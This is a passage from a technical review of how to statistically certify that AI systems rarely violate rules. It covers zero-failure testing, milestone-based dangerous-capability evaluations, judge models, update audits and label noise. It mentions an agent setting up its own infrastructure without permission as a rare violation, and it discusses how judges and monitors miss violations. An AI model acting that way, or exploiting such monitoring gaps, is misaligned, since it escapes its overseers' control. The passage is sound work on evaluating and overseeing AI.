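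Salako and Muhammad also show how much a result can depend on unsupported details of a familiar prior. They ask how many clean runs it takes to claim, with a probability of about 99%, that the next 46 runs will all be clean. Under the uniform prior, it takes 4,602. They then keep only three facts about that prior: the probability it gives to rates below 1 in a million, to rates between that and 1 in 10,000, and to higher rates. Under the worst prior that agrees with these facts, it takes 46,861. This worst prior puts nearly all its weight at a rate of about 1 in 4,200, which takes many clean runs to rule out. The uniform prior needs far fewer runs because it spreads the same weight over much higher rates, although nobody has given a reason for doing so.

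*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) argues that nobody has to believe in the worst prior. An assessor could have held it given the evidence, and would then be right to doubt the system even after the test. This is the paper's answer to the objection that no sensible person believes in such a prior, especially as its shape depends on the test results. The worst prior also changes with the claim, and Zhao and colleagues show that reusing one claim's worst prior for another can give an answer that is too optimistic. Their model treats trials as independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that if the assessor allows for dependence, clean runs can eventually lower confidence.

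### Evidence from earlier versions and other sources

Zhao and colleagues extend their method so that clean labels collected before a repair still count afterwards, if the assessor can state a confidence φ that the new version is no worse. Suppose the old assistant has passed with 7,500 clean labels and 90% prior confidence. If the assessor is certain the repair did no harm, the new version needs no new labels. At 99% certainty their formula requires about 2,100 new labels, and at 80% about 19,300.

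The last figure is larger than the 7,500 that the old version needed. In the worst case that 80% confidence allows, the old version did well because it was almost perfect, and the repair made it worse. Beyond a certain point, more clean labels for the old version make this explanation more probable and so raise the number needed for the new one.

The saving therefore depends on how well the assessor can defend a figure such as 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on a simple safety mechanism that engineers can verify separately from the machine-learning parts. For the refund assistant, this could be a small program that checks each refund notice against the payment record and blocks false ones. For the language model alone, a belief in p = 0 is much harder to defend, because the model samples words partly at random and gives almost any text some probability.

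Experts can disagree even about conventional software. Bishop and colleagues describe the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. The software of its main protection system was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the development process, testing and code analysis gave enough confidence in this figure. The regulators accepted 1 in 1,000 instead, after a review showed that the plant would still be safe enough. Extensive statistical testing later supported the weaker figure.

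### What failure-free operation can support

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) studied how strong prior beliefs would have to be to replace a long test for requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. They start with an assessor who knows almost nothing about the failure rate. If the software has run for t₀ hours without failing, the assessor's probability that it will survive another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t = t₀. So an assessor who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must first observe a billion such hours.

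The same holds for conversations. After 30,000 clean labels, enough to certify a rate below 1 in 10,000, an assessor with a uniform prior should still assign a probability of about one half to seeing at least one false refund notice in the next 30,000 conversations.

Littlewood and Strigini then ask what an assessor would have to believe in advance to reach even odds of a million failure-free hours after a test of only a thousand. Before the test begins, one prior that leads to this conclusion already gives a 46% chance of surviving a million hours, and another gives 49.9%. The thousand hours of testing add almost nothing, so the assessor has to be almost as confident before the test as after it.

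They doubt that other evidence can justify such strong beliefs. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor had no earlier view of it, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%. With this as the prior confidence in the example above, the refund assistant would need about 5,500 clean labels. But the developer would have to know that all ten earlier assistants met the goal of 1 in a million, and showing this with the zero-failure test takes about three million clean labels per assistant.

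Mathematical proofs apply to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, and that description may not match reality. Combining a good track record with a long clean test gives more confidence than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini expect no dramatic improvement. They conclude that nobody could validate ultra-high reliability in systems that depend on complex software.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument about twenty years after writing it and found its basic message still valid. They object to readers who cite them for a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, because what an assessor can show depends on the system, the available evidence and the testing budget. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but this shifted the doubt to other questions, such as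 whether the check that separates correct runs from failures is reliable.

They would mainly give more weight to confidence in a claim and to the probability that a system is perfect. Good engineering practice aims to remove all faults, so in their view it is evidence for p = 0 rather than for any particular low failure rate. Assigning some probability to p = 0 also removes the floor that Bishop and colleagues found.

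### Splitting a task into milestones

Researchers have begun to apply sets of priors to language models. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) calculate a range of posteriors instead of a single one in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. They assume each task starts in a fresh chat session, and note that agents whose steps depend on one another through memory or tools need a different model. But when a task has many steps, testers can also test the steps separately.

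Some violations, such as an agent setting up its own infrastructure without permission, can happen only after a long series of successful steps. Complete successes may be too rare to observe. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024) therefore divided such tasks into milestones and ran the agent several times from a prepared state just before each one. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) work out what testers can conclude if all these attempts fail.

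In their model, the agent must pass k milestones in order, and each attempt at milestone i succeeds with probability pᵢ. In deployment the agent has B milestone attempts in total, and a failure sends it back to the last checkpoint. The model ranges from having no checkpoints, so that every failure restarts the task, to having one after every milestone, so that the agent never loses progress. The certificate is an upper bound of ε on the probability that the agent completes the whole task within B attempts.

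The calculation begins by counting the ways to finish. If every failure restarts the task, the agent needs k successes in a row. Such a run can end at B − k + 1 different attempts, so the probability of completion is at most

(B − k + 1) · p₁ · p₂ · … · pₖ.

If the agent keeps its progress, the k successes can fall on any k of the B attempts. The first factor then becomes the number of ways to choose k attempts out of B, which is usually far larger.

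Failed test attempts limit how large the success rates pᵢ can be. If testers make n attempts at each milestone, all of them fail with probability (1 − p₁)^n · … · (1 − pₖ)^n. The testers rule out every combination of success rates for which this probability is below α. They can issue the certificate if the probability of completion is at most ε for every remaining combination.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to a result from Phuong and colleagues, in which two Gemini models failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. Of the combinations of success rates not ruled out at 97.5% confidence, the one with the largest product has a rate of 8.8% at every milestone. The chance of passing all four in a row is then about 1 in 16,600. To support the same limit by testing only the complete task, people would have to judge about 61,000 failed runs instead of 40 failed attempts.

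The guarantee from these 40 failures depends on what happens after a failure in deployment. If every failure restarts the task, they certify a completion probability of at most 1% over 169 attempts, or over 185 with a computer-assisted calculation. If the agent keeps its progress, they certify this for only 10 attempts, because the agent then needs just four successes in total. At a success rate of 8.8%, the probability of getting them is 0.8% within 10 attempts and 1.2% within 11.

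The paper also proves a lower bound, using the same reasoning that shows the zero-failure test is optimal. The tester needs enough attempts that every agent above the risk limit fails them all with probability at most α. This holds even if the tester chooses each milestone based on earlier results, and the best plan fixed in advance comes within k attempts of the minimum.

For rare risks, a certificate at confidence 1 − α takes at least about ln(1/α) · (B/ε)^(1/k) failed test attempts if every failure restarts the task, and ln(1/α) · B/(k! · ε)^(1/k) if the agent keeps its progress. Here k is the number of milestones, B is the number of attempts in deployment, and ε is the risk limit. With four milestones, a million attempts in deployment, a limit of 1 in 10,000 and 97.5% confidence, the minimum is about 1,200 failed test attempts in the first case and 16 million in the second.

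Checkpoints also affect how testers should allocate their attempts. Suppose three milestones come before a checkpoint and one comes after it. With enough attempts in total, the agent will almost certainly pass the last milestone once it gets there, so testing that milestone adds almost nothing. The best plan is then to divide nearly all attempts equally among the first three.

These savings depend on two assumptions that the test does not check. The first is that the success rate from a prepared state is at least as high as the agent's chance of passing that milestone in deployment, whatever has happened earlier in the run. The second is that the agent cannot complete the task without passing every milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example with two milestones, where the agent passes both if a hidden condition holds and neither if it does not. If the condition holds in a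 fraction r of runs, tests from fresh states show a success rate of r at each milestone. This suggests r² for the whole task, but the true probability is r. When r is 1%, the agent succeeds in about one run in 100, while the estimate is one in 10,000. They also cite a 2024 analysis by Højmark and colleagues, which reports that milestone-based estimates can be lower than the success rates on complete tasks.

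The assumption would be very valuable for the refund assistant if it held. With the checking program in place, a customer sees a false refund notice only if the model writes one and the program fails to block it. The developer could treat these as two milestones. Suppose people label 150 random conversations and find no false notice from the model, and the program then blocks all 150 known false notices it is given. By the certificate above, these 300 labels would be enough to certify that customers see false notices in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations, at 95% confidence.

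But the program may miss the same false notices that the model writes by mistake, for example because an unusual payment record leads both to make an error. Littlewood and Strigini described this problem in 1993 for programs that separate teams had written to do the same job. Using several such programs improved reliability much less than it would have if they had failed independently, partly because some inputs were hard for all of them. If the program misses every false notice that the model actually writes, only the 150 clean conversations count, and they support a limit of about 1 in 50.

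## Mathematical results: choosing which rollouts people label

A judge model can score a million conversations cheaply, and people can then read mostly the suspicious ones. Suppose the refund assistant breaks its rule in exactly 1 of 10,000 conversations, and the judge model has a sensitivity of 0.9 and flags 1% of all conversations. A million conversations then contain 100 false refund notices, with 90 among the 10,000 flagged conversations and 10 among the 990,000 unflagged ones. A flagged conversation is about 900 times as likely to be a violation as an unflagged one.

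Using the judge to choose which rollouts people label greatly reduces the number of labels needed to estimate the violation rate, but it barely reduces the number needed to certify a limit on that rate unless the developer also knows how many violations the judge misses.

### Sampling by score band

In stratified sampling, the developer sorts the rollouts into bands by judge score and draws a random sample from each band. If band k holds a share w_k of all rollouts and people label n_k of them, the estimate adds up the observed violation rates p̂_k of the bands, weighted by their shares:

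p̂ = Σ w_k · p̂_k, with variance Σ w_k² · p_k(1 − p_k)/n_k.

For a fixed number of labels, the variance is smallest when n_k is proportional to w_k · √(p_k(1 − p_k)), a rule called Neyman allocation. In the example, 23% of the labels should go to flagged conversations, although these are 1% of the traffic. People then need to label about 41,800 conversations to estimate the violation rate with a standard error of one fifth of its value. They would need to label 250,000 if the conversations were chosen purely at random.

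The weak point is the unflagged band. It gets about 32,200 of the 41,800 labels, but people find only 0.3 violations there on average, and in 72% of samples they find none. The usual formula for the standard error uses the observed rates, so in those samples it treats the unflagged band as if it had no violations. If people find one, that single label adds 0.00003 to an estimate of about 0.00009.

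### Unequal probabilities and inverse weights

The developer can also give every rollout its own probability π of being labeled, as long as this probability is known and above zero. Let H be 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and let ξ be 1 if people label the rollout and 0 if they don't. With N scored rollouts, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/N) Σ ξ · H/π, with variance (1/N) · (E[H/π] − p²).

A violation that had a 1 in 100 chance of being labeled counts as 100 violations, which on average makes up for the similar ones that nobody read. The estimate is therefore unbiased no matter how bad the judge is. Its variance depends mainly on violations that had a small chance of being labeled, which are the ones the judge missed.

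Suppose people read all 10,000 flagged conversations out of a million and a random 1 in 100 of the rest, which makes 19,900 labels. Each violation found in the unflagged sample then adds 1 in 10,000 to the estimated rate, which is as much as the target rate. If all the labels are clean, they support a 95% limit of only about 1 in 3,300, because people read just 9,900 unflagged conversations. The same number of clean labels on random conversations would support a limit of about 1 in 6,600, so concentrating on suspicious conversations makes the certification result worse in this example.

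### Correcting the judge's average

*Prediction-powered inference* starts from the judge's own average. As Wu, Nair and colleagues explain in *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), the method uses a model's predictions in place of the missing labels and corrects the resulting error with a smaller set of real ones. If the judge gives scores G to N rollouts and people label n random ones, the estimate is

p̂ = (average of G over the N rollouts) + (average of H − G over the n labeled ones).

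The variance is about Var(G)/N + Var(H − G)/n. Scoring takes little effort, so N can be very large, and the second term matters most. That term is small if the judge usually agrees with people, and does so more often than chance would explain. This is hard to achieve when violations are rare, because false alarms alone can make H − G vary much more than H does. In the example, the judge raises 9,910 false alarms per million conversations, which contain 100 violations. Using its flags in this formula therefore takes about 98 times as many labels as ignoring the judge.

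A later version of the method, called PPI++, multiplies the judge's scores by a coefficient, which is close to zero for an uninformative judge. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the required number of labels then falls by about R², the share of the variation in human labels that the predictions explain. A judge that explains half of the variation saves about half of the labels. For a judge that only says yes or no, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, give the formula

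R² = (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)² · p(1 − p) / (F(1 − F)),

where F is the share of rollouts that the judge flags. In the example R² is 0.008, so the judge saves fewer than one label in a hundred. To save half of them at the same sensitivity, it could flag only about 1.6 of every 10,000 conversations, and more than half of its flags would have to be correct.

| How the developer uses the judge | Labels needed for a standard error of 0.00002 |
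|---|---|
| Not at all | 250,000 |
| Random labels, correcting the average of its flags | 24.6 million |
| Random labels, with the best coefficient | 248,000 |
| To split the labels between flagged and unflagged conversations | 41,800 |

When violations are rare, a judge with many false alarms is useful mainly for choosing which rollouts people read. If people have already labeled a random sample, the judge's average score adds very little.

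### Active inference

*Active inference* combines the correction with unequal sampling probabilities. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, average the quantity

G + (H − G) · ξ/π

over all T scored rollouts. Unlabeled rollouts contribute only the judge's score, and labeled ones also contribute a correction. The mean squared error of this average is

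(1/T) · (Var(H) − E[(H − G)²] + E[(H − G)²/π]).

To keep the error low, people should label more often where the judge is likely to be wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, for a fixed budget, the best π is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on that rollout. People should label every rollout above a certain level of uncertainty. In the refund example, with each score G set to the true violation rate in its band, people following this rule read flagged conversations about 30 times as often as unflagged ones, the same ratio as in Neyman allocation.

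They also work out when a judge is worth paying for. If the developer labels a fixed share of rollouts regardless of their scores, a judge helps only if its mean squared error is below c_h/(c_h + c_g) times the variance of the human labels, where c_h is the cost of a human label and c_g is the cost of a judge score. For the refund judge to help, each score would have to cost less than about 1/124 as much as a human label, and even then the savings would be tiny.

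In their main experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often GPT-4 beats Claude 2.1 in a public set of paired answers. For a typical error of 5 percentage points, active labeling needed about 40% of the budget required by the expensive rater alone. The expensive rater was a majority vote of ten outputs from another language model, not a person. On a question-answering dataset with human labels, choosing rollouts by the judge's uncertainty was only slightly better than choosing them at random, because the estimated uncertainty varied little between answers. An error of 5 percentage points is 500 times the target rate for the refund assistant.

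Earlier active methods go through the rollouts in a fixed order and decide whether to label or skip each one. Wu and colleagues choose the next rollout from the whole remaining pool and can retrain the predictor after each label. Their estimate is unbiased for any number of labels if every remaining rollout keeps some minimum chance of selection. Its confidence interval is approximate because it assumes the estimate follows a bell curve. Their original variance formula sometimes made the intervals too narrow, so they added a correction. On eight datasets, the method was more efficient than the fixed-order one in the vast majority of settings, but some comparisons with simpler methods showed that adapting can also make results worse.

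### Certifying when the judge's misses are unknown

A certificate has to allow for every violation rate that the labels have not ruled out, including high rates among unflagged rollouts. If people label n_k rollouts in each band and all are clean, the combinations of band rates that remain possible at confidence 1 − α are those for which the product of all the (1 − p_k)^n_k exceeds α. The highest overall violation rate among these combinations is about

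ln(1/α) · (the largest w_k/n_k).

In this worst case, all the violations are in the band where people read the smallest share of the rollouts. The developer's best strategy is therefore to have people read the same share of every band, as random sampling does on average. For a target of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, the developer needs about 300 clean labels on flagged conversations and 29,700 on unflagged ones, the same total of 30,000 as without a judge. Even if people had already read every flagged conversation, the developer would still need the 29,700 labels on unflagged ones.

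No rule for choosing conversations avoids this. If the judge misses all of an assistant's false notices, people will find no violations in the flagged band. In the unflagged band, the assistant is as likely to get only clean labels as any other assistant with the same violation rate there. Splitting the scores into finer bands doesn't help, because the missed violations could all be in whichever band people read least.

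Now suppose that the developer knows the judge's sensitivity to be at least 0.9. If the assistant breaks the rule in 1 of 10,000 conversations, at least 0.00009 of all conversations are flagged violations. The judge flags 1% of conversations, so at least 0.9% of the flagged ones are violations. People can rule this out by labeling n flagged conversations without finding a violation, where

0.991^n ≤ 0.025, which gives n = 409.

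The error probability here is 0.025 because the developer needs the other half of the usual 5% to establish that the judge's sensitivity is at least 0.9. People test this by giving the judge n known violations and checking that it flags all of them. A judge with a sensitivity below 0.9 passes with probability below 0.9^n, which is at most 0.025 when n is 36. With 36 known violations and 409 flagged conversations, the developer would need 445 labels instead of 30,000.

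The 36 violations are hard to find. If the violation rate is 1 in 10,000, people have to label about 360,000 random conversations, twelve times as many as the zero-failure test requires. If the assistant's rate is a tenth of the target, they have to label 3.6 million. They would find 36 violations after labeling about 4,000 flagged conversations, but the judge has already caught all of these, so they provide no information about the violations it misses.

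A weaker claim about the judge helps only a little. To show that its sensitivity is at least 0.5, people need six violations, all caught by the judge, and then 736 clean labels on flagged conversations. Finding six violations by random sampling still takes about 60,000 labels.

### Known violations from another source

The developer can avoid this circularity only by getting violations some other way. Testers can write false refund notices or provoke them with difficult prompts. Earlier versions of the assistant and customer complaints may supply more. The developer can also alter a copy of the assistant so that it breaks the rule often.

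The calculation requires a random sample of 36 violations from the assistant's normal use. Violations from other sources can easily be more obvious. A tester who writes a false notice knows it is false and may make the contradiction plain, while customers complain only about the notices they recognize as false. The bias is harder to notice in violations from earlier versions of the assistant. If the developer used the judge to find failures and then fixed their causes, the remaining failures are disproportionately the ones the judge misses.

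The only direct remedy is to show that the judge catches natural violations as reliably as it catches test cases, which again requires natural violations. If the judge catches 90% of the test cases but only 30% of the assistant's own false notices, 409 clean labels on flagged conversations support a limit of about 1 in 3,300 instead of 1 in 10,000.

Judges make different errors on different material. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared language models with human raters on online comments. On news sites, Claude Haiku flagged 12% of the harmless comments without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. The presence of at least one such word raised Haiku's false-alarm rate by 16.9 percentage points on news comments, by 2.9 to 7.8 points on four collections of forum comments, and not at all in chatbot dialogues.

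Most of this evidence is about false alarms, but Yue and Vance also report a case in which sensitivity depended on context. When the Qwen model's input included the comment being replied to, it detected 27% of toxic replies to civil comments but only 17% of toxic replies to toxic comments. A judge tested on violations in polite conversations could therefore miss a larger share of violations in heated ones.

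### Modeling the judge's errors

Some methods estimate the judge's error rates from a labeled sample and then use them to interpret its flags on a much larger one. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn this into a certification test. If the violation rate equals the target ε, the judge should flag a share of rollouts equal to

false-alarm rate + (sensitivity − false-alarm rate) · ε.

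The policy passes if the judge flags fewer rollouts than this by a margin that allows for chance in the flags and uncertainty about both error rates. Feng and colleagues prove that the test can pass good policies more often than human labels alone would, if the judge is accurate enough. They also find a large gap between their test and an ideal version in which the judge's error rates are known exactly. Their main example uses a target of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels.

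The approach becomes impractical when the target is 1 in 10,000. The refund judge would flag 1.000% of conversations from an assistant at the target and 0.991% from a flawless one. To detect this difference, the developer has to know the judge's false-alarm rate very precisely. Under Feng and colleagues' formula, people would have to label about 3.4 million harmless conversations to give a flawless assistant even odds of passing, even if the developer already knew the judge's sensitivity. The formula cannot estimate sensitivity if the labeled sample contains no violations, because it divides by the number of labeled violations.

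Shen and colleagues, whose group overlaps with Feng's, estimate the violation rate and the judge's two error rates together by maximum likelihood. They restrict the error rates to 75% intervals calculated from the human labels, which keeps a small labeled sample from producing absurd values. On a set of toxic comments and a set of unsafe model answers, the restriction reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. A version that treats bands of judge confidence separately reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when there were few labels.

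The estimate is biased if the assumed ranges are wrong. Shen and colleagues show that when failures are rare, errors in the assumed false-alarm rate matter far more than errors in the assumed sensitivity. In the refund example, with a very large number of judge scores, assuming a false-alarm rate of 1.00% instead of 0.99% lowers the estimate by about 0.00011, which is more than the target rate. The method aims for a good estimate on average and gives no guaranteed upper limit, so it cannot replace a certificate.

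Both methods also need the judge to have the same error rates in the labeled sample and the larger one. Random selection ensures this, but reusing error rates from last month or from an older assistant does not. Yue and Vance show that a correction can make a result worse when error rates vary within the data. In human labels, toxicity fell by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply, but in Haiku's labels it rose by 0.93 points. Correcting Haiku's result with its average error rates increased the false rise to 2.02 points.

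### Methods that stay valid whatever the judge does

Yue and Vance's own method, Threadsafe, uses the judge only to choose which comments people label and to predict the remaining labels. The developer first collects a tenth of the labels as a pilot sample and fits a model that predicts human labels from the judge's scores, other classifiers and each comment's place in the conversation. The developer then collects the rest in four waves, refitting the model before each. A comment's chance of selection is proportional to its weight in the quantity being estimated, times √(q(1 − q)), where q is the predicted probability that the comment is toxic. For a plain violation rate, all weights are equal, so this is Neyman allocation again.

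To limit the damage from a bad model, the method moves uncertain predictions toward one half and draws at least a tenth of each wave uniformly at random. Inverse weighting then makes the estimates of averages and trends unbiased, even if the judge has access to the human labels and its scores are designed to mislead.

Yue and Vance ran 500 simulated audits for each method and label budget on comment datasets that people had already fully labeled. With 1,000 to 8,000 labels, Threadsafe's 95% intervals contained the right value 94.9% of the time on average, and 91.6% of the time for the worst combination of judge, dataset, budget and estimated quantity. With 250 labels, PPI++'s intervals contained the right value only 55% of the time in the worst case. Threadsafe's intervals for trends were 19% narrower than those of active inference, so Threadsafe would need about a third fewer labels to reach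 the same width.

These results are strong for estimation, but the intervals rely on a bell-curve approximation. In every collection, at least 7.5% of comments were toxic or otherwise harmful. If the violation rate were 1 in 10,000, a sample of 8,000 labels would usually contain no unflagged violation, and the approximation would fail as described above for score bands.

Other methods avoid the approximation. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) shows that any test based on e-values has a version that uses predictions, and that the developer can keep improving both the predictor and the choice of which cases to label while the test runs. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) also allows stopping at any time. Its experiments included judges that shared a strong bias, had highly correlated errors, or all failed together on about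 8% of the cases. The method stayed valid in each test because its validity depends on the random choice of cases, not on the judges' accuracy. It also needed the fewest human labels of the methods compared.

Validity of this kind does not reduce the minimum number of labels needed when violations are rare. Suppose the gambler from the sequential tests bets against a violation rate of at least ε, using inverse weights, and every rollout has at least a chance m of being labeled. A violation in a rollout with chance m counts as 1/m violations, so the gambler can stake only a fraction of about m without risking bankruptcy. Each rollout in which people find no violation then multiplies the score by at most about 1 + m · ε. Reaching a score of 20 therefore takes at least about 3/(m · ε) rollouts. People label at least a share m of them, so the minimum is again about 3/ε labels.

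### Certifying an update

A developer who replaces a model with a new version can save labels without knowing anything about a judge's misses. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, runs the old and new models on the same inputs. When their outputs match, both models are right or both are wrong, so those inputs cannot make the new model worse than the old one. People need to label only the inputs where the outputs differ.

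Let d be the share of inputs on which the models disagree, and let τ be the largest increase in the error rate that the developer will accept. The increase can never exceed d, so the developer can certify the update without any labels if unlabeled traffic shows that d is below τ. Otherwise, people label a random sample of the disagreements. An e-process turns these labels into a limit on the increase that remains valid whenever the developer stops. A judge can help select the disagreements, but selecting a case because its outcome already looked bad, for example after a customer complaint, would invalidate the guarantee.

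Balachandran proves that when two models' outputs differ on a share d of inputs, the number of labels needed to compare them grows as d²/τ², apart from logarithmic factors, and that no method can do better in the hardest cases. The comparison takes on the order of d/τ² inputs, because the difference in the models' errors has a variance of at most d, but only the inputs where the outputs differ need labels. A developer who doesn't check where the models disagree has to label all d/τ² inputs.

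The experiments covered 785 pairs of old and new classifiers, including fine-tuned language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. With a tolerance of 1 percentage point, 56% of the audits of harmless updates needed no labels. When the two models disagreed too often to skip labeling, the median audit took 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labeling random inputs. The procedure raised no false alarms in 2,406 opportunities and detected 98.6% of the updates that increased errors by at least 2 points.

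In a separate comparison on harmless updates where the models disagreed more often, this method used a median of 70 labels, compared with 2,098 for random labeling and 2,845 for a prediction-powered method. The prediction-powered method used the most because it still chose which inputs to label at random, and the models agreed on most of them.

The proof covers losses that depend only on a model's output and the correct answer. Balachandran excludes open-ended text that a judge has to assess, and two versions of a chatbot rarely write the same text. The refund rule could come closer to meeting the assumption if the assistant announced refunds only through a fixed template. Software could then check whether each version sends the notice when given the same customer message and payment record.

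Suppose the two versions differ on this in 1 of 1,000 cases, and the developer accepts an increase in the violation rate of 1 in 20,000. Violations are so rare here that a sample of disagreements with no violations by the new version is enough. At an error probability of 0.025, people need to label 72 disagreements. If they find no violations, the new version can break the rule in at most about 5% of disagreements, and 5% of 1 in 1,000 is 1 in 20,000.

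This certifies only the change between versions. If the old assistant sends false notices in 1 of 100 cases and the new one makes the same mistakes, the update passes without any labels, because people never see cases where the versions agree. To conclude that the new assistant's violation rate is at most 1 in 10,000, the developer also needs a certificate that the old one's rate was at most 1 in 20,000. At the remaining error probability of 0.025, that certificate takes about 73,800 clean labels, more than twice as many as testing the new assistant directly. The method saves labels when the developer already has a strong certificate for the old version and updates the assistant often.

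However, frequent updates use up the margin. Balachandran shows how to divide one error probability among an unlimited series of audits so that, with high probability, every verdict is correct. But each correct verdict still allows the violation rate to rise by up to τ. After ten updates with a tolerance of 1 in 20,000, the rate could have risen by 1 in 2,000, five times the target.

Old records are even less useful when agents take many steps. In *AGENT-RISK* (2026), Zhao, Xu and colleagues reran 99 logged episodes of an agent in a command-line sandbox, with the same inputs and random seeds. The original model reproduced every episode, but a new model reproduced none. The developer therefore couldn't use the old records to assess the new model and would have to run and judge new episodes from scratch.

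Old records are easier to reuse when the model stays the same and only a safety mechanism around it changes. The researchers logged 7,200 episodes and considered two gates that refuse risky actions and let the agent try again. The gates would have intervened in 14% and 41% of the episodes. By rerunning only these episodes from saved states, the researchers predicted harm rates of 27.9% and 15.8%, close to the 28.8% and 16.5% in live tests. A developer who adds a stricter check on refund notices could likewise keep the old labels for conversations in which the check never intervenes. This works only if the assistant behaves the same until the check acts. When the researchers told the agent about a gate in its prompt, episodes ended early more often than the old records had predicted.

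## Mathematical results: mistaken labels and dependent rollouts

Most of the counts so far assume that every human label is correct and every rollout is independent. If readers miss some violations, the number of labels needed rises only moderately, but false alarms can make a clean sample impossible. When rollouts repeat the same prompts, 30,000 labels can be no more informative than 1,500 labels of independent rollouts.

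### Missed violations and false alarms

Suppose readers have sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f. The observed rate, meaning the share of rollouts that they call violations, combines the violations they catch with their false alarms:

observed rate = s · p + f · (1 − p).

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

p = (observed rate − f) / (s − f).

If readers miss some violations but never raise false alarms, an assistant whose true violation rate is the target ε has an observed rate of s · ε, where s is the readers' sensitivity, the fraction of violations they catch. The zero-failure test then needs about 3/(s · ε) clean labels. For a target of 1 in 10,000, a sensitivity of 0.8 raises the number of labels from 29,956 to about 37,400, which takes another 250 hours of reading. A developer who ignores the misses and stops at 29,956 has certified only that the violation rate is below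 1 in 8,000.

False alarms are a much bigger problem. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, readers would wrongly flag about 30 of 29,956 conversations even if the assistant were flawless. The chance that they would flag none is less than one in a trillion. For a flawless assistant to have a 90% chance of a sample with no flags, the false-alarm rate would have to be below about 1 in 284,000.

The developer can subtract the expected false alarms, but doing so takes far more labels. With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, readers flag 0.108% of conversations from an assistant at the target and 0.100% from a flawless one. The developer then needs about 460,000 labels to give the flawless assistant a 50% chance of passing. As with a judge model, the developer must also know the false-alarm rate almost exactly, because with these numbers, overestimating it by 0.008 percentage points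 makes an assistant at the target look flawless.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) face the same problem in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, where they estimate how often Pinterest users see content that breaks the platform's rules. A language model supplies their labels, but the same algebra applies to human labels. When 0.1% of views are violations and the false-alarm rate is also 0.1%, about half of all flags are false. If the violation rate were 1 in 10,000 with the same false-alarm rate, more than nine in ten flags would be false. Their rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. They estimate both error rates on a subsample drawn the same way as the main sample, because content that many people see may be harder or easier to judge than the rest.

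### Second readings and adjudication

Readers flag few conversations, so rechecking those takes little work. Missed violations are harder to find because they are among the tens of thousands of conversations that readers labeled harmless.

In *adjudication*, another reader settles a disputed label. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), a benchmark of posts from the social network Bluesky, had two people label every post and a third resolve their disagreements. The table compares this scheme with two cheaper ones for a target violation rate of 1 in 10,000. Each reader has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and readers make mistakes independently.

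| Scheme | Combined sensitivity | Conversations | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading, then an error-free check of each flag against the payment record | 0.80 | 37,400 | 37,500 |
| One reading, then a second reader who must confirm each flag | 0.64 | 46,800 | 46,900 |
| Two readings, then a third reader for disagreements | 0.90 | 33,400 | 66,900 |

The second scheme loses sensitivity because both readers must catch a true violation, and each overlooks a fifth of violations. The third has the highest sensitivity but takes the most labels, so it makes sense when conversations are scarcer than reading time. Otherwise, the developer does better to have people read more conversations once each and to give the person who checks the flags better evidence.

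The developer still has to show that the readers' sensitivity is at least 0.8. It can do this by mixing known false refund notices into the readers' work without telling them. If the readers catch all 17 planted notices, their sensitivity is at least 0.8, with an error probability of 0.025. This leaves an error probability of 0.025 for the clean labels, which raises the number needed from 37,400 to about 46,100. As with judge models, the test works only if the planted violations are as hard to spot as the natural ones.

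The weakest assumption in this arithmetic is that readers make mistakes independently. The false alarms that reach a second reader are harder to judge than typical harmless conversations. Dobi and colleagues report that when experts at Pinterest recheck content that the model wrongly flagged, they typically find borderline material. If a second reader also gets half of these cases wrong, 15 of every 30 false alarms remain.

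Shared misunderstandings are worse because they produce no disagreement. Suppose the training materials lead all readers to believe that "processed" means "approved", and a fifth of the assistant's false notices use that word. Ten readers per conversation would miss the same fifth that one reader would. None of these errors would reach the adjudicator, and agreement among the readers would be high.

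### How much people disagree about violations

Researchers usually report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Kappa equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two readers of the Bluesky posts had a kappa of 0.813. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behavior in AI models, three pairs of people judged whether model responses showed a particular violation. They agreed on 88.9% of 90 items, with a kappa of 0.76. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts had a kappa of 0.692 on 270 model responses.

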